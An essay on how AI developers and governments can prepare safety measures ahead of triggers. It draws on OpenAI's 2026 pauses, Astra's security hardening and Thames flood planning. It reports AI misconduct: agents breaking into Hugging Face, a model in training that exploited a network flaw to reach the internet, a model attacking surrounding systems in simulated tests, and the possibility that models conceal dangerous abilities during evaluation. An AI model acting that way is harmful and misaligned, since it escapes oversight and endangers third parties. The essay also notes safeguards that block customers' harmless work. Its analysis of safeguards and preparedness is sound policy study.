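In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed how much a company can do at short notice. OpenAI was responding to the tests of Astra, which were planned, and to an unplanned event, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July. Several of its steps concerned *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the rewards it earns.

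| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Right after the break-in | Stopped its leading models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| Summer, announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads |
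| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new rules |
| 1 September | Limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| After 20 September | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |

Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

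These steps use substantial computing power and disrupt work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what it monitors. The safeguards can also stop customers' harmless work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not resume their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

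As her remark describes, if a company pauses until a protection is ready, the wait delays the company instead of leaving everyone else exposed. A pause is therefore the only measure that can substitute for others that are late, but it works only at the company that pauses, and only for as long as that company is willing to accept the delay.

The weeks of work also left gaps. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but roughly one in twelve still got through. On 20 September, after the hardening, a research model in training found a flaw in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet.

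Some of the work that made Astra safer began well before August. In a simulation modelled on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits the improvement partly to long-running alignment research, which had results ready to use in August.

OpenAI strengthened the encryption of its model weights in those weeks, but no company could have put the slower protections in place, such as a shielded data centre or chips that nobody has designed. The pauses also didn't give any government more inspectors or a finished standard.

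The planned trigger also came too late to prevent the accident. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models it hadn't placed at that level. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not turned them on where the agents were running.

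### Preparing the slow parts

A planner can keep the trigger and shorten the activation time by doing the slow work beforehand. This gives the planner *optionality*, the ability to switch a measure on quickly when it becomes necessary. The SL5 Task Force, for example, aims for activation within six months. Suppose SL5 has a lead time of 30 months, and a company completes 24 months of that work in advance. At a doubling time of four months, the company can set its trigger at about a third of the threshold, instead of the less than a hundredth it would need without the preparation.

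Companies have to settle the slow parts early, including chip requirements. Nevo wants the pilot sites for SL5 to serve also as emergency facilities for models that turn out after training to need protection. He also suggests a national reserve of critical AI components, modelled on the US oil reserve, so that a country could expand secure capacity quickly. Neither proposal would force a company to work at SL5 before it had to.

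Governments can also do the slow parts of lawmaking in advance. Ministers can keep a draft bill ready, as British officials did before the pandemic. A legislature can go further and pass an *if-then* rule, which is already law but binds companies only once a stated event occurs, so the legislature doesn't have to act after the event. The European Commission's rejected plan to tie the AI Act's high-risk duties to the readiness of standards was similar. One drawback of such triggers is that companies can't know in advance the date when the rules will bind them.

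Standby contracts do the same for staff and services. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators can get access to unfinished models, source code and training data. The agreements are for ongoing work, not emergencies, but evaluators who already have access and know a company's systems should be able to examine a worrying new model sooner than those who must first negotiate terms.

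### How London plans for floods

Flood engineers have more practice than AI planners at choosing warning signs that leave enough time to act. In 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed more than 300 people in England. Parliament authorised a barrier across the Thames in 1972, and engineers finished it in 1982, 29 years after the flood. A replacement may take about as long, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, planned for a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but also tested its options against an extreme case of 2.7 metres.

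Its plan, Thames Estuary 2100, dates from 2012 and works in four steps:

1. Find the water level at which the present defences will no longer protect London well enough.
2. Estimate how long the next measure takes, including planning, permission and construction.
3. Work back from that level to the lower one at which someone must decide.
4. Monitor ten indicators, such as sea level, river flow and the condition of the walls, and move the decision point if they change faster or slower than expected.

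In the third step,

trigger level = threshold level − rate of rise × lead time

Suppose the defences are adequate until the sea has risen 90 centimetres, and a new barrier takes 30 years to put in place. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, the agency has to decide on the barrier by the time the rise reaches 66 centimetres. If it rises 15 millimetres a year, the agency has to decide by 45 centimetres.

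In 2023 the agency brought forward the date for raising the walls through London from 2065 to 2050. It also plans to decide by 2040 whether to replace or upgrade the barrier and how, which leaves 30 years to finish the work by 2070.

The method also applies to AI, but the trigger has to be set much further below the threshold. The sea rises by roughly equal amounts each year, so the planner subtracts the rise expected during the lead time, and even a 30-year project can have a trigger at about three-quarters of the threshold. For an ability that doubles every four months, the planner has to divide the threshold by the growth expected during the lead time, so a 30-month project needs a trigger at less than a hundredth of the threshold. The agency reviews its plan every five years, during which such an ability would double 15 times.

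Single indicators can mislead in London as well. In the winter of 2013–14 the agency closed the Thames Barrier 50 times, far more than in any earlier season, but mostly because of heavy river flow rather than a higher sea. Because the agency tracked ten indicators and had time to wait, it did not have to base its decision on one wet winter. AI planners need several indicators for the same reason, but they have less time to compare them.

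Anyone can read a tide gauge, but the best measurements of AI belong to companies that could lose business if those measurements triggered action. Stelling and colleagues add that AI systems might conceal dangerous abilities during tests.

### The risk of preparing the wrong thing

To prepare early, people need to know what to prepare. The British scholar David Collingridge described why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, applies to safety measures as well as to the technology they are meant to control.

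*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two examples of technology outpacing legislation. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. Changing the bill's $100 million threshold would have taken a new bill. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete.

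In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come fast. That would give society time to learn from small harms. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and fail badly if one model became available to others. They recommend *resilience* instead, through defences that limit damage whatever its source, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. Resilience also requires, in their view, expertise in government and better reporting of incidents.

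Astra's rapid progress doesn't refute them, since they distinguish between what AI can do and how quickly people put it to use. Their view is harder to apply to dangers that need few users. A single group of attackers can exploit a new cyber ability without waiting for the economy to reorganise, and nobody can learn gradually from the theft of a model's weights. Building resilience also takes time. Hospitals and power companies can't replace their old software in a month, so the argument is more a reason to change which measures people begin early than a reason to wait.

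Winter and Bullock accept much of the worry about locking in the wrong design. They argue that governments should hold off on strict rules and build up the ability to make good ones. They want governments to collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, and let agencies update legal definitions instead of fixing them in statute. They also propose a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom a government could call on in an emergency. Most of this would be useful in many possible futures. For example, experts who understand frontier models could respond to an unexpected danger that existing rules don't cover.

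That is a good reply when the slow part is people and information, but a weaker one when it is buildings and chips. Preparing those means committing to a design, because a company can't start building a data centre that hasn't been specified. SL5's designers still disagree about how much shielding SL5 needs.

### Cost, upkeep and the decision to activate

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on their options. Even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being wasted, they write, the remaining 5 percent would justify its cost a thousand times over. For that to hold, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost. It might be worth that much, but knowing this doesn't help a planner choose between a reserve corps and a secure data centre when both need the same few specialists. Their view that such preparation hardly burdens companies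 is also much more plausible for reporting rules than for SL5, which would change how a laboratory trains its models.

Somebody also has to maintain an option until the trigger comes. Suppose a measure would take 30 months to put in place from scratch and 6 months with preparation. If AI crosses the threshold without warning, preparation shortens the exposure by two years. The owner pays for the preparation once and for its upkeep every year, perhaps for a decade in which nothing happens, and a budget for something nobody uses is easy to cut.

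A secure data centre or a reserve of experts needs regular exercises, because staff can make serious mistakes when an emergency requires work on a scale they have never attempted. In 2012 the US government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. The government activated the contract when Covid-19 came, and in early 2021 workers at the plant contaminated enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for about 15 million doses. The plant's staff had never produced vaccines on anything like that scale.

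Even a prepared company can lose the people who would act on a warning sign. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the same month as the break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company denied this and said the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and they would have the same trouble checking any option that a company says it is maintaining.

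The last difficulty is that someone must decide to use the option. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them, and they cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. Their caution is reasonable, but it means that a government could see the danger and still lack the authority to act. If-then rules would help, provided people agree on whether the triggering event has happened. Anthropic made differing statements in November about its threshold for automated research, so a rule tied to that threshold could have ended up in court just when it was needed.

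Warnings can also become routine. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. No court has tested that figure. If a few of the others came earlier, a trigger worded as "the first loss of control" would have been met before July, and nobody outside the company would have known.

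One way around this is to make stopping the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Work would stop unless someone could show good evidence for continuing, whereas an ordinary trigger lets work continue until a test finds a warning sign and someone acts on it. A slow or reluctant decision would therefore delay training rather than the protection. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and it would still judge its own evidence.
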